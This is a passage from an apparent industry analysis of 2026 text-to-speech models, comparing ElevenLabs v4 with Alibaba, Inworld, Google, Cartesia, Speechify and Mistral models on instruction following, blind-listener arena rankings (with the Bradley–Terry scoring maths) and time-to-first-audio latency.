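For most customers, the clearest advance over the released Qwen3-TTS models is that one model can both clone a voice and follow instructions on delivery. Users can write these instructions in ordinary language or put tags in the script. Alibaba added 86 tags, including "[gasp]", "[giggles]" and "[angry]", which can apply to a phrase or a single word.

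The evidence on how well the model follows instructions is thin. Xiang and colleagues tested it on 440 cloning tasks with instructions about emotion, speed or volume, and it scored 80.5 out of 100 in English, compared with 64.1 for CosyVoice 3. Gemini again did the scoring. On the more complex instructions, its judgments matched those of human judges on only 56.7% of yes-or-no criteria, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a separate test, human listeners preferred the new model to an unnamed earlier one for following instructions by 44.8% to 30.9%. If the rest were ties, the new model won 59% of the decided votes. None of the paper's own human tests included ElevenLabs.

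### The missing weights and the September successor

In its launch post, Alibaba offers Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS only through Model Studio, its cloud service. Build Fast with AI, a website that reviewed the model the next day, says its weights can't be downloaded. Alibaba published a detailed paper about the design, so researchers can imitate the method if they have their own data and computers.

Alibaba gave no reason in its launch post for withholding the weights. One plausible reason is that a downloadable version would have competed with its own paid service. Alibaba had already kept one speech model closed, Qwen3-TTS-Flash in 2025. But Xiang and colleagues list CosyVoice 3, the new model's direct predecessor, among the open models, so this time Alibaba closed a series that it had previously shared.

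Alibaba replaced the model after two months. On 23 September, five days before v4, it announced Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS as one of five audio models, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new version transfers a voice between languages more naturally and takes instructions about emotion, speed and style. The report describes large price cuts for the hosted models and does not mention a download.

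A second model from the same launch, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Next, competes more directly with v4 in drama and games. It generates voices, sound effects and background noise together from a script, reference recordings and timestamps. A radio producer could ask for two characters arguing in a kitchen and specify the second when a plate breaks. ElevenLabs' documentation for v4's sound tags doesn't describe such exact timing.

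### Inworld, Google, Cartesia and Speechify

Four other companies released closed speech models in 2026 that competed with ElevenLabs for customers. The dates and language counts below come mostly from the companies that made the models. The date for Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 comes from Together AI's *Cartesia Sonic 3.5*, and Cloudflare's *Inworld TTS 2* separates Inworld's finished languages from its experimental ones.

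| Model | Release in 2026 | Main use | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 15 April (preview) | Directed scenes and dialogue | More than 70 |
| Sonic 3.5 | 3 May | Voice agents | 42 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 | 5 May (research preview) | Live conversation | 15, and more than 90 experimental |
| Simba 3.2 | 8 July | Streamed English speech | 1 |
| Sonic 3.6 | 27 August | Voice agents | 44 |
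| Simba 3.5 | 21 October | Streamed speech | 48 |

Inworld's model differs most from the others in its input. Inworld AI's *Realtime TTS-2* (2026) explains that the model receives the sound of earlier turns in a conversation as well as the text it has to speak. The recording reveals whether a caller who said "I'm fine" was cheerful or close to tears, which a transcript doesn't. In Inworld's demonstration, the model reads "Okay, so what do you want to do next?" brightly after a joke and softly after bad news.

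This could give Inworld an advantage in support calls, where a speech model that receives only text has to infer the caller's mood from the words. But the recordings reach the model automatically only inside Inworld's own conversation service. A customer who sends it text from another company's agent software can still direct the voice with phrases such as "[speak sadly, as if something bad just happened]", but that software has to detect the sadness first. ElevenLabs similarly linked its speech model to its own agent product by tuning v4 Turbo together with ElevenAgents.

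Inworld AI doesn't describe the new model's architecture. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the previous model, *Inworld TTS 1.5 Max*, describes it as an autoregressive transformer, and the new model may well have kept that design. Inworld also hasn't published how often the new model judges a caller's mood correctly. A wrong guess could be worse than a neutral voice, for example if the agent sounded amused by a complaint.

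Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS had already beaten Voxtral TTS in Mistral's listening tests. Three weeks after Mistral published those results, Google released a newer version, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) describes how users write a scene, give each character a profile, add notes on pace, tone and accent, and use tags to change the delivery mid-sentence. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, was surprised by Google's sample prompt, which produces only a few short sentences but describes a glass-walled London studio at ten at night and a presenter bouncing to the music.

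This is close to what ElevenLabs offers in v4, and Google offered it five months earlier. The two companies differ more in live use. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* lists text as the only input and no support for the Live API, Google's interface for spoken conversation. The model therefore competed with v4 more than with v4 Turbo. Google had not disclosed its design either, but it says all the model's audio carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that software can detect.

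Cartesia concentrates on voice agents, and its models rest on a different kind of network. Baseten's *Sonic 3.5* describes that version as built from state space models. A transformer compares each new step with all the earlier ones, so the work per step grows with the length of the audio. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it. In the simplest form,

new summary = A × old summary + B × new input

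where A controls how much of the past to keep and B how much of the new input to add. Step 3,000 takes no more work than step 3, which suits a long phone call. The drawback is that the summary has limited room, so the model has to discard some detail from earlier in the call.

Cartesia released Sonic 3.6 less than four months after 3.5. Cartesia's *Sonic 3.6* says that the model adjusts its pace to the emotional content of the text without needing tags, and slows down naturally around an "um" in the script. It also handles Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, which matters for an Indian call centre whose chatbot writes the way its customers type. Cartesia claims that the model correctly pronounces confirmation codes and words like "record", whose pronunciation depends on their meaning, but gives no error rates.

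Customers can also choose a dated version of Sonic 3.6 that Cartesia promises never to change. A bank that has tested a voice on 500 account messages doesn't have to repeat the test because of an unannounced update. This removes one of the usual disadvantages of a closed model, though Cartesia could still withdraw the version.

Speechify built its business on an app that reads text aloud, and it credits the app's tens of millions of listeners for its attention to efficiency. Speechify's *Simba 3.2 and the models endpoint* describes Simba 3.2 as built for streaming. Speechify's *API* shows that the model had eight voices at release, all speaking English. Speechify later opened it to cloned voices and to every English voice in a catalogue of nearly a thousand. Simba 3.2 was almost level with Alibaba's model in July, but a company that needed Spanish could not use it.

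Simba 3.2 accepts the SSML pause commands that v4 lacks, so it could suit a meditation app or language course that needs pauses of an exact length. Speechify is stricter than most about cloning. Since September, Speechify (2026) has required a recording of the speaker reading a phrase it issues, as proof of consent. It also offers a public tool that checks audio for its watermark.

After v4 came out, Mistral announced its closed Voxtral 3 family on 20 October, and Speechify launched Simba 3.5 the next day. Simba 3.5 supports 48 languages, which removes its predecessor's main limitation, and every voice in the catalogue can speak all of them. Speechify still recommends using a voice native to the language, as Alibaba does for the preset voices of Qwen3-TTS.

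## Which models blind listeners preferred

Companies that test their own speech models choose the sentences, voices and competing models, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. Artificial Analysis puts models from different companies through the same blind test. On 2 August 2026, eight weeks before v4 came out, its *Speech Arena Leaderboard* covered 92 models. Eleven v3 was tenth, and the best open-weight model was twentieth.

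### From votes to scores

A voter hears two clips of the same text and must pick one, with no option to call a tie. The clips play in random order, and the voter learns which models made them only after voting, if at all. Visitors to Artificial Analysis' public voting page, *Speech Arena*, must hear at least three seconds of each clip. But most of the votes come from paid listeners. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the English panel consists of native speakers living in the United States or Britain, and the firm checks their ranking against the public's.

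The texts cover customer service, entertainment, assistants and knowledge sharing, and some contain awkward strings of letters and digits. Artificial Analysis sets all clips to the same loudness so that a model can't win votes by being louder. It generates only one clip per model for each text, so voters don't hear how much a model's output varies between attempts.

The firm then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives every speech model a strength, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B is

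P = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

With strengths of 3 and 2, voters should choose A 60% of the time. The published scores put these strengths on the Elo scale, where multiplying a strength by ten adds 400 points. Written in terms of the gap between A's score and B's, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Voters prefer the higher-rated model 57% of the time when it leads by 50 points, 64% when it leads by 100, and 76% when it leads by 200.

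Real votes rarely fit the formula exactly. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A also beats C in 60 of 100. The first two results each imply a gap of 70 points, which would put A about 141 points above C and give it 69 wins against C instead of 60. Artificial Analysis resolves such conflicts by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Here, those scores put A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. They predict 57 wins for A against B and 63 against C. Neither prediction matches the 60 wins A got, but together they add up to its actual total of 120.

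A single score can't show that a model does well against one rival and badly against another. It also weights old and new votes equally.

Scores measure only differences between models, so the firm fixes one model in each arena at 1,000 points. In August that model was Zonos-v0.1, from February 2025. Each other score has a 95% interval, whose half-width for closely matched models is roughly 680/√n points, where n is the number of comparisons. For Speechify's Simba 3.2, which had 1,632 comparisons, this gives about 17 points, and the published figure is 16.

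### Provider voices and controlled voices

In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses voices supplied by its maker. Artificial Analysis tests up to eight voices per model, two for each combination of gender and accent (American or British). It picks voices that the maker displays prominently, leaves out heavily stylised ones, and lets makers request particular voices. Most customers start with these voices, so the arena tests roughly what they hear. But a maker can gain votes by hiring an actor with a pleasant voice, without improving its software.

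The Controlled Voice Arena removes that advantage by having every model clone the same eight professional recordings, four American and four British. Voters compare pronunciation, pacing and sound quality in what should be the same voice. A model with excellent stock voices and mediocre cloning would do worse here. The arena also ranks models separately in up to nine other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese, with one male and one female voice in each and native speakers as judges.

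Many open-weight models come without stock voices, so Artificial Analysis has them clone voices from clips of professional voice actors, even in the Provider Voice Arena. Their scores there can depend on how well they clone, while closed rivals use voices that their makers chose and tuned. That may put open models at a disadvantage, though anyone who downloads a model without stock voices also has to clone one.

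The firm fits the two arenas separately, so a score of 1,177 in one can't be compared with 1,229 in the other.

### The ranking before v4

The table lists selected models from the Provider Voice Arena on 2 August. The last column applies the formula to each model's gap from Eleven v3.

| Rank | Model | Access | Score | Comparisons | Share expected to prefer Eleven v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simba 3.2 | Closed | 1,229 ± 16 | 1,632 | 42% |
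| 2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | Closed | 1,227 ± 16 | 1,611 | 42% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Closed | 1,212 ± 13 | 2,978 | 44% |
| 5 | Sonic 3.5 | Closed | 1,202 ± 14 | 2,457 | 46% |
| 9 | Realtime TTS-2 (preview) | Closed | 1,189 ± 14 | 2,190 | 48% |
| 10 | Eleven v3 | Closed | 1,173 ± 12 | 3,920 | – |
| 20 | Fish Audio S2 Pro | Open weights | 1,123 ± 14 | 1,734 | 57% |
| 29 | Eleven Multilingual v2 | Closed | 1,097 ± 11 | 7,476 | 61% |
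| 35 | Eleven Flash v2.5 | Closed | 1,081 ± 11 | 5,697 | 63% |
| 38 | Voxtral TTS | Open weights | 1,070 ± 14 | 1,736 | 64% |
| 48 | Kokoro 82M | Open weights | 1,055 ± 11 | 5,305 | 66% |
| 81 | Qwen3 TTS | Open weights, version not named | 915 ± 14 | 2,577 | 82% |

Eleven v3 was 56 points below the best closed model and 50 points above the best open one. All the models that had overtaken ElevenLabs on quality by August were closed. Eleven v3's lead over open models was modest, since a listener would choose Fish Audio's model over it about 43% of the time.

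The two-point gap between Simba 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus is too small to show which one listeners prefer. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the gap is √(16² + 16²), or about 23 points. Shrinking that margin to two points would take roughly 128 times as many votes, or more than 200,000 for each model. Even a real two-point lead would hardly matter to a buyer, because the leading model would win only 50.3% of comparisons.

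The arena tests only English in American and British accents, and it leaves out strong regional accents. ElevenLabs' support for many languages therefore doesn't improve its ranking, and Simba 3.2 could come first with only English. Listeners can vote after three seconds, so the results don't show whether a narrator is still pleasant after an hour.

The scores of ElevenLabs' models mostly fit the company's descriptions. The company had called Flash slightly worse than its slower Turbo models, and Turbo v2.5 had 1,098 points to Flash's 1,081, which means listeners would prefer Turbo about 52% of the time. Eleven v3 scored 76 points higher than the 2023 model Multilingual v2.

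Later in August, Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gave Eleven v3 Conversational, the version tuned for live dialogue, a score of 1,220. This would have put it third in the table above, 47 points ahead of v3. The result is surprising because ElevenLabs had recommended the ordinary v3 for quality, but two of the arena's four categories are customer service and assistants, which the conversational version is designed for. ElevenLabs was therefore closer to first place before v4 than v3's rank suggests.

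### Fish Audio S2 and the other open models

Fish Audio's S2 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 57 points higher than the company's OpenAudio S1 from June 2025. It also beat two ElevenLabs models that customers still use. Listeners would be expected to prefer it to Multilingual v2 54% of the time and to Flash v2.5 56% of the time.

Fish Audio then released S2.1 Pro in June. It scored 1,139, but Artificial Analysis still named S2 Pro the highest-ranked open-weight model, so it evidently doesn't count S2.1 Pro as open. People who stay with the downloadable S2 Pro give up little that listeners can hear in this test, because the 16-point gap between the two models is smaller than their combined margin of error of about 20 points.

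S2 Pro may be stronger at cloning than its twentieth place suggests. Le Fil IA's *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026) reports that the voice company Hume published a ranking of 11 models on 10 September, in which three people rated copies of 25 voices from 1 to 5. S2 Pro came first (4.03), ahead of Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 (3.70) and Multilingual v2 (3.68), and Eleven v3 came last (2.91). This is weak evidence, because Hume sells voice models and Le Fil IA publishes articles by AI agents without human review. But Mistral's and Alibaba's measurements also showed that v3 copied voices poorly.

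Artificial Analysis classed 15 of the 92 models as open-weight. Among these, Step Audio EditX ranked next after S2 Pro with 1,108 points, followed by Voxtral TTS with 1,070, Magpie-Multilingual with 1,062 and Kokoro with 1,055. Kokoro, released in January 2025, has 82 million parameters, and Voxtral has more than 40 times as many. Voxtral's 15-point lead over Kokoro is within their combined margin of error, so listeners may not prefer the larger model for ordinary English sentences. Any advantage would have to come from elsewhere, such as Voxtral's range of emotion or its control over a particular voice.

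Qwen3 TTS did far worse, with 915 points. It's unclear from its row which of Alibaba's released models it covers. Presumably it refers to the downloadable family, since the closed Qwen3 TTS Flash has its own row, with 933 points. That family includes models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and some have preset voices while others clone voices. The presets include no female native English speaker, so Artificial Analysis may have used cloned voices for at least some of the clips.

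Qwen3-TTS had fewer word errors and greater likeness than Multilingual v2 in Alibaba's own English tests. If its arena score is right, though, voters should prefer Multilingual v2 in 74% of comparisons. Chance can't explain the 182-point gap, because the intervals are 14 points or less.

Qwen3-TTS did better in other listening tests, including *Raon-OpenTTS*'s, than in the arena. The arena puts it level with XTTS v2, a downloadable model from 2023, but in Baroudi and colleagues' test its clones fooled people at least four times as often as XTTS v2's. The most likely explanation is that the arena's version, voices or settings suited the model badly. Developers considering Qwen3-TTS should listen to the exact version and voice they plan to use before ruling it out because of its arena score.

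### Mistral's results against the arena's

Mistral's listening tests covered several models that also appear in the arena, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The table shows Mistral's win rates with stock voices, converted into leads in points.

| Voxtral TTS against | Emotion in Mistral's test | Mistral's win rate | Implied lead | Lead in the arena, 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
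| Flash v2.5 | Implied by the text | 58.3% | 58 | −11 |
| Eleven v3 | Implied by the text | 55.4% | 38 | −103 |
| Eleven v3 | Specified | 51.0% | 7 | −103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | Implied by the text | 37.1% | −92 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | Specified | 35.4% | −105 | 33 |

Mistral's lead over Flash disappears in the arena, where the two models are level within the margin of error. The arena results differ much more from Mistral's claim of parity with v3, because arena voters would be expected to prefer v3 in 64% of comparisons.

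The results for Google suggest that Mistral did not design its test to favor its own model. Voxtral lost badly to Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS in that test, yet it leads the December 2025 version of the same Google model in the arena. Mistral's set-up therefore hurt Voxtral against Google, although it helped Voxtral against another competitor.

The treatment of ties explains a little of the difference. Mistral excluded ties, while arena voters have to pick a winner. If a fifth of Mistral's comparisons were ties and listeners had split evenly on them, the 58.3% would fall to 56.6%, and the lead over Flash would fall from 58 points to 46.

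Language could explain the result for Flash but not for v3. One of Mistral's four voices was French, and the arena uses only English. If each voice received the same number of votes and the three English voices did as well as the arena predicts, the French voice would have needed to win 88% of its comparisons with Flash to bring Voxtral's overall win rate up to 58.3%. That is high but possible, since Voxtral beat Flash by almost the same margin in Mistral's Spanish cloning test. On the same assumptions, the French voice would have needed to win 115% of its comparisons with v3, which is impossible.

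The emotional prompts are a good explanation for Google's lead. Most of Mistral's sentences called for a particular feeling, and Gemini models did very well at following directions in Alibaba's tests. The arena includes customer service lines and factual explanations, where an expressive reading may win few extra votes or even lose some. But emotional prompts should also have widened v3's lead over Flash, since ElevenLabs built v3 for expression. Mistral's two win rates imply a lead of only about 20 points, compared with 92 in the arena.

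The choice of voices is therefore the most likely cause of the disagreement over v3. Mistral compared each of its voices with a competitor's voice of the same sex and accent, so one dull ElevenLabs voice could have affected a quarter of the votes. Artificial Analysis uses up to eight voices per model and picks ones that the model's developer promotes. ElevenLabs also improved v3 when the model left alpha in February, and Mistral may have tested the older version.

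The arena is the better guide for a buyer who wants ordinary English speech in a stock voice, because it has more voices and a neutral organiser. Mistral's test is more relevant to someone who needs strongly emotional speech and can supply a matching reference recording, a case the arena doesn't cover.

### How first place changed hands in 2026

Inworld led the ranking as new competitors began to appear in 2026. Modular (2025), which runs Inworld's models on its platform, announced in November 2025 that Inworld TTS 1 Max ranked first. By 7 April 2026, its successor, TTS 1.5 Max, was first with 1,217 points and Eleven v3 was second with 1,177, according to Magic Hour, a website that collects scores from several rankings. Later in the spring, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* listed Inworld at 1,208, just ahead of Google's new Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS at 1,204.

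The lead then changed three times in about two months. On 3 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fun-Realtime-TTS had taken first place. It still led on 22 June, with 1,224 points to Gemini's 1,222 on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus was first at its launch on 20 July, with 1,237 points (凤凰网科技, *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Simba 3.2 was narrowly ahead of it.

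Eleven v3's score hardly changed between April and August. Artificial Analysis' *Eleven v3 Quality ELO, Speed & Price Analysis* listed it at 1,176 points in late April, and OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* listed it at 1,178 in May. By August it had 1,173. Listeners still liked v3 about as much relative to the older models, but it fell from second place to tenth because other companies released models they preferred. None of the models that passed it had open weights.

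The leaders' scores tended to fall after their early success. Inworld's TTS 1.5 Max, which the ranking now lists as Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, went from 1,217 in April to 1,196 in August. Inworld's Realtime TTS-2 dropped from 1,212 to 1,189 between 22 June and 2 August, and Alibaba's model lost ten points in 13 days. These changes are small enough to be mostly chance, but all three are declines. This is expected when several models are nearly equal, because the one in first place has probably had some luck with its early votes, and luck averages out as more votes come in.

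New clips can also change a score. When a company makes a material update, Artificial Analysis lists the new version separately, generates all its clips again and starts counting votes from zero. xAI's speech model had 1,200 points in June. The August ranking lists a SpaceXAI TTS with 1,101 points and only 561 comparisons, so the entry could well reflect a new version or new clips.

### Eleven v4's first place

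Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that Artificial Analysis ranked v4 first. They don't say this about v4 Turbo, so a company choosing a voice for phone calls can't rely on that ranking.

By the day of v4's launch, the Chinese financial news item *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, from 华尔街见闻, had reported that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led the Controlled Voice Arena with 1,177 points. ElevenLabs' first place was therefore probably in the Provider Voice Arena, although v4 could also have overtaken Alibaba's model once it had enough votes.

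If the two companies did lead different arenas, both claims can be true. V4's result would matter more to a podcast producer who wants a good ready-made narrator, and Alibaba's to a publisher that has its own narrator to clone, since every model in that arena worked from the same recordings. ElevenLabs promoted v4 partly on its improved cloning, so second place in the Controlled Voice Arena would be less flattering than the company's headline suggests.

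A model can rank first with only a small lead, as Simba 3.2 did in August, when it was ahead by two points. If the top scores had not changed, v4 would have needed a score of only about 1,230 to pass it. At that score, about 58% of listeners would have preferred v4 to v3, and at most 51% would have preferred it to Simba. With the usual number of votes for a new model, v4's margin of error would have been about 16 points either way, too wide to separate it from the next few models.

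ElevenLabs' own blind tests imply a much bigger lead, at least 108 points over every competitor. If its toughest opponent in those tests was as good as Simba 3.2, v4 should score around 1,337 in the arena. The highest score reported between April and August was Alibaba's 1,237. A score near 1,337 would strongly support ElevenLabs' results, while one near 1,240 would suggest that its tests favoured v4. Either score would put v4 first, so first place alone doesn't confirm the 75% average that ElevenLabs advertises beside it.

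The rankings may also have changed since September. Speechify released Simba 3.5 and Mistral released Voxtral Mini TTS 3 in October, and no model had held first place for long since the spring.

### Rankings that ask a different question

A general preference vote can hide mistakes. Someone who picks the warmer of two voices may not notice, or may forgive, a wrongly read reference number. Artificial Analysis therefore has a second test, called Pronunciation Robustness, in which every model reads the same difficult sentences in one American voice. They include heights such as 6'2", email addresses, place names and words like "wound", whose sound depends on the meaning. For nearly all the clips, at least three reviewers decide whether each marked expression was natural and correct, and the score is

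score = Yes answers / (Yes answers + No answers)

Reviewers can say that they can't tell, and the firm excludes those answers. A bank or a pharmacy should give this score more weight than the arena's, because its callers need to hear the right dose or account number more than they need a pleasant voice.

In Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, expert listeners hear two clips in American English and choose the one that sounds more human in everyday conversation. This criterion is narrower than preference, so a polished newsreader's voice could lose here even if it would win many votes in Artificial Analysis's arena.

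*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* scored speech systems on eight groups of capabilities. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that no configuration ranked in the top five in all eight. Buyers therefore have good reason to consider their task, such as long narration or emotional dialogue, before the overall ranking.

People who have already decided to run a model themselves can consult a newer comparison, Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026). It appeared on 30 September, two days after v4, and focuses on open-source models, multiple languages and voice cloning. It could help a Portuguese or Hindi broadcaster, for whom the Provider Voice Arena's American and British accents are of little use. Its title includes the phrase "scalable evaluation", which usually means automatic scores. If so, the leaderboard will be better for finding models that skip words than for predicting which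 voice listeners like, and it won't show how close the open models have come to v4.

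## How quickly each model starts to speak

Voters in the Speech Arena hear finished clips, so a model loses no votes for taking three seconds to start. But a phone caller who asks a question and hears three seconds of silence may well say "Hello?" and talk over the answer. Most companies publish a figure for this delay, but they start and end the measurement at different points.

### What a caller waits for

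The wait begins when the caller stops talking. An agent built from separate parts must first detect that the caller has finished, and then a language model must write a reply. LiveKit, whose software runs voice agents, assumes an agent can start talking once the model has written its first complete sentence, and LiveKit's *Benchmarks* times models on that basis. According to gmagazine, that sentence takes from 354 milliseconds with Gemma 4 31B to 1,404 milliseconds with GPT-5.5.

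Some speech models can start on less than a sentence, and Qwen3-TTS needs only one character. Other systems wait for a minimum amount of text. ElevenLabs' *Latency optimization* gives the example of a customer who sets the minimum at 125 characters. "The last train to Bath leaves at nine" has 37, so the model would not start until more text arrived. An automatic mode avoids this delay.

The text then travels to the speech company's servers, where the model generates its first tokens and a decoder turns them into sound. The audio travels back to the listener. Together, the two trips take 20 to 200 ms over the public internet, according to ElevenLabs. The listener's audio player may then hold back the first half-second or so to guard against stuttering. On a phone call, the sound also has to cross the telephone network. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*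 (2025) therefore separates the "mouth-to-ear" gap, which the caller hears, from the shorter gap inside the agent's platform.

The first audio a model returns may be silent. Coval, an independent company that continuously times speech services, started counting this silence as part of the delay on 3 June 2026. The delay it reported for Gradium, a company that sells speech models, rose that day from 171.9 ms to 429.6 ms, although Gradium had changed nothing. Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model* (2026), written jointly with Coval, reports that the old model opened with a median of 225 ms of inaudible sound. Gradium then trained a model that opens with none. In September, silence made up 28% of the delay across Coval's board. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 returned its first audio in 151 ms, the second-fastest time, but another 134 ms passed before a listener could hear anything.

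### Seven figures for one model

ElevenLabs' latency figures for Flash v2.5 depend on what is being timed. The company used to give the model's inference time as 75 ms and now gives a median of about 100 ms, both excluding network time. It tells customers to expect the first data over a websocket in 100 to 150 ms in North America, Europe and South East Asia, and in 150 to 200 ms in South Asia and North East Asia.

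Delays were longer in outside tests. Coval measured a median of 185 ms, including network delay and opening silence, according to results republished by Gradium (2026). Vapi, which sells voice-agent software, measured 197 ms over 50 trials. In its own March test from Paris, Gradium measured 277 ms, or 324 ms when the program had to open a new connection first.

All of these figures could be accurate, but a customer who plans for "100 ms" may get two or three times that. Coval's figure is probably the most useful because it measures what a listener hears and Coval doesn't sell speech. It still leaves out the time needed to open a connection, which Gradium puts at 50 to 200 ms. An agent can avoid repeating that delay on every reply by keeping the connection open.

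### ElevenLabs' 150 milliseconds

Staniszewski and Dabkowski give a median of about 100 ms for inference and about 150 ms to first speech for v4 Turbo. Their chart's text description gives a range of 262 to 814 ms for the other models but doesn't name them. ElevenLabs called the image file "Latency-with-silence", which suggests that the company counted any silence at the start, as Coval did.

If so, only about 50 ms remains for the network and the silence. That is possible on a computer close to ElevenLabs' servers, but a caller in Nairobi would wait longer. Flash v2.5 has the same inference time as v4 Turbo, and in Coval's test the network and silence added about 85 ms to that time. A similar delay would put v4 Turbo at around 185 ms as well.

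The chart's range for the rivals is harder to accept as representative of the market. On 8 September, three weeks before v4 came out, three services on Coval's board had medians below 150 ms: Fluxions' vui (51 ms), Inworld's TTS Flash 2 (75 ms) and Palabra's TTS v1 (103 ms). Inworld's larger TTS 2 took 170 ms. ElevenLabs must therefore have left out the fastest services or timed them in conditions that made them slower. v4 Turbo's 150 ms is a good result for an expressive model, but the chart doesn't show that it is the fastest on sale.

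### Voxtral TTS on a chip and on Mistral's servers

Mistral timed Voxtral TTS on one H200, a data-centre graphics chip from Nvidia, with 500-character texts and a ten-second recording of the voice. The first audio arrived after 70 ms with a single request. Because requests share the chip, the delay rose to 331 ms with 16 requests at once and 552 ms with 32.

Even so, the model generated speech faster than it played. The real-time factor for each request rose from 0.103 to 0.302, still well below 1, and Mistral found that listeners' players never ran out of audio. Total output rose twelvefold, from 119 characters a second to 1,431, while the delay before the first sound rose about eightfold.

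Much of Voxtral's speed on a single request came from software. Voxtral runs its flow-matching network 16 times for every frame, and sending the chip each small instruction separately wastes time. Mistral recorded the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replayed it for every frame. This cut the delay from 133 ms to 70 ms and the real-time factor from 0.258 to 0.103, without changing the model.

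Customers of Mistral's paid service wait much longer. Mistral reports a processing time of about 90 ms, but says the first audio takes about 0.8 seconds to arrive in PCM, an uncompressed format, and about 3 seconds in MP3. The model accounts for roughly a ninth of the PCM delay. MP3 stores sound in pieces of well under a tenth of a second, so compression alone can't explain the extra two seconds. The service may collect a lot of audio before it sends any.

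Mistral's launch page, *Voxtral TTS*, claims that Voxtral's time to first audio is similar to that of Flash v2.5. The comparison is fair for the models alone but not for the services, since ElevenLabs delivers Flash's first data within 200 ms in every region it lists. Someone who downloads Voxtral and runs it well could offer callers a faster start than Mistral's own service does.

### Why one Qwen3-TTS tokenizer starts sooner

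Alibaba's two tokenizers for Qwen3-TTS differ in how much speech the model must generate before a listener can hear any of it. The 25Hz version's flow-matching network works on blocks of eight tokens and uses the next block to shape the current one, so it can't start on the first block until the language model has produced 16 tokens, or 640 ms of speech.

The first block yields 320 ms of spectrogram. To produce the waveform at any point, the vocoder needs the next 130 ms of spectrogram, so the first playable packet contains only about 190 ms of sound. In the sentence about the train, the model has to generate roughly "The last" before the listener hears "The". After that, every eight new tokens produce another 320 ms.

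The 12Hz decoder uses only past frames, so it has no such wait. Alibaba sends four frames at a time, because many tiny packets would create extra work for the server. The times in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* allow a rough breakdown for the 1.7B models with a single request:

25Hz: 13 ms to start + 16 tokens × 7 ms + 25 ms to decode = 150 ms

12Hz: 13 ms to start + 4 frames × 21 ms + 4 ms to decode = 101 ms

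Alibaba labels the 21 ms as the time for a whole packet, but that figure is consistent with its published real-time factor only if it is the time for one frame. *VoiceChat-TTS* also measured about 20 ms per frame. On these figures, a server that sent the first frame on its own could start in about 38 ms.

The difference grows when the chip handles several requests at once. With six requests, the 25Hz model takes 523 ms to start speaking, including 147 ms of decoding, while the 12Hz model takes 333 ms and still decodes in 5 ms. Their real-time factors are 0.725 and 0.463, so the 25Hz model has much less room for further requests. With one request, the 25Hz model's factor is slightly better, at 0.253 compared with 0.313. The 25Hz model's slower start hardly matters for long narration, where it made fewer word errors.

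Alibaba's headline delay of 97 ms is for the smaller 12Hz model, and it rises to 299 ms with six requests. Alibaba describes the hardware only as "a single typical computational resource", so a developer can't tell whether to expect the same delay from a data-centre chip or a gaming card.

### Which figures can be compared

The table collects the main figures. All the Coval results are from 8 September, before v4 came out.

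| Model or service | Delay | What the figure counts | Conditions | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 Turbo | about 100 ms | Inference | Median, no network | ElevenLabs |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | about 150 ms | Time to first speech | Median, silence probably included | ElevenLabs |
| Eleven Flash v2.5 | about 100 ms | Inference | Median, no network | ElevenLabs |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | about 165 ms | Inference | Median, no network | ElevenLabs |
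| Voxtral TTS | 70, 331, 552 ms | First audio from the chip | 1, 16 and 32 requests on one H200 | Mistral |
| Voxtral TTS, hosted | about 0.8 s or 3 s | Request to first audio | PCM or MP3 | Mistral |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz 0.6B | 97, 179, 299 ms | First packet from the chip | 1, 3 and 6 requests, hardware not named | Alibaba |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz 1.7B | 101, 195, 333 ms | First packet from the chip | 1, 3 and 6 requests, hardware not named | Alibaba |
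| Qwen3-TTS 25Hz 1.7B | 150, 284, 523 ms | First packet from the chip | 1, 3 and 6 requests, hardware not named | Alibaba |
| Inworld TTS 2 | 170 ms | Network, inference and silence | Median of 480 samples | Coval |
| Eleven Flash v2.5 | 185 ms | Network, inference and silence | Median of 480 samples | Coval |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 269 ms | Network, inference and silence | Median of 480 samples | Coval |
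| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | 293 ms | Network, inference and silence | Median of 480 samples | Coval |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 320 ms | Network, inference and silence | Median of 480 samples | Coval |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 ms | Network, inference and silence | Median of 480 samples | Coval |

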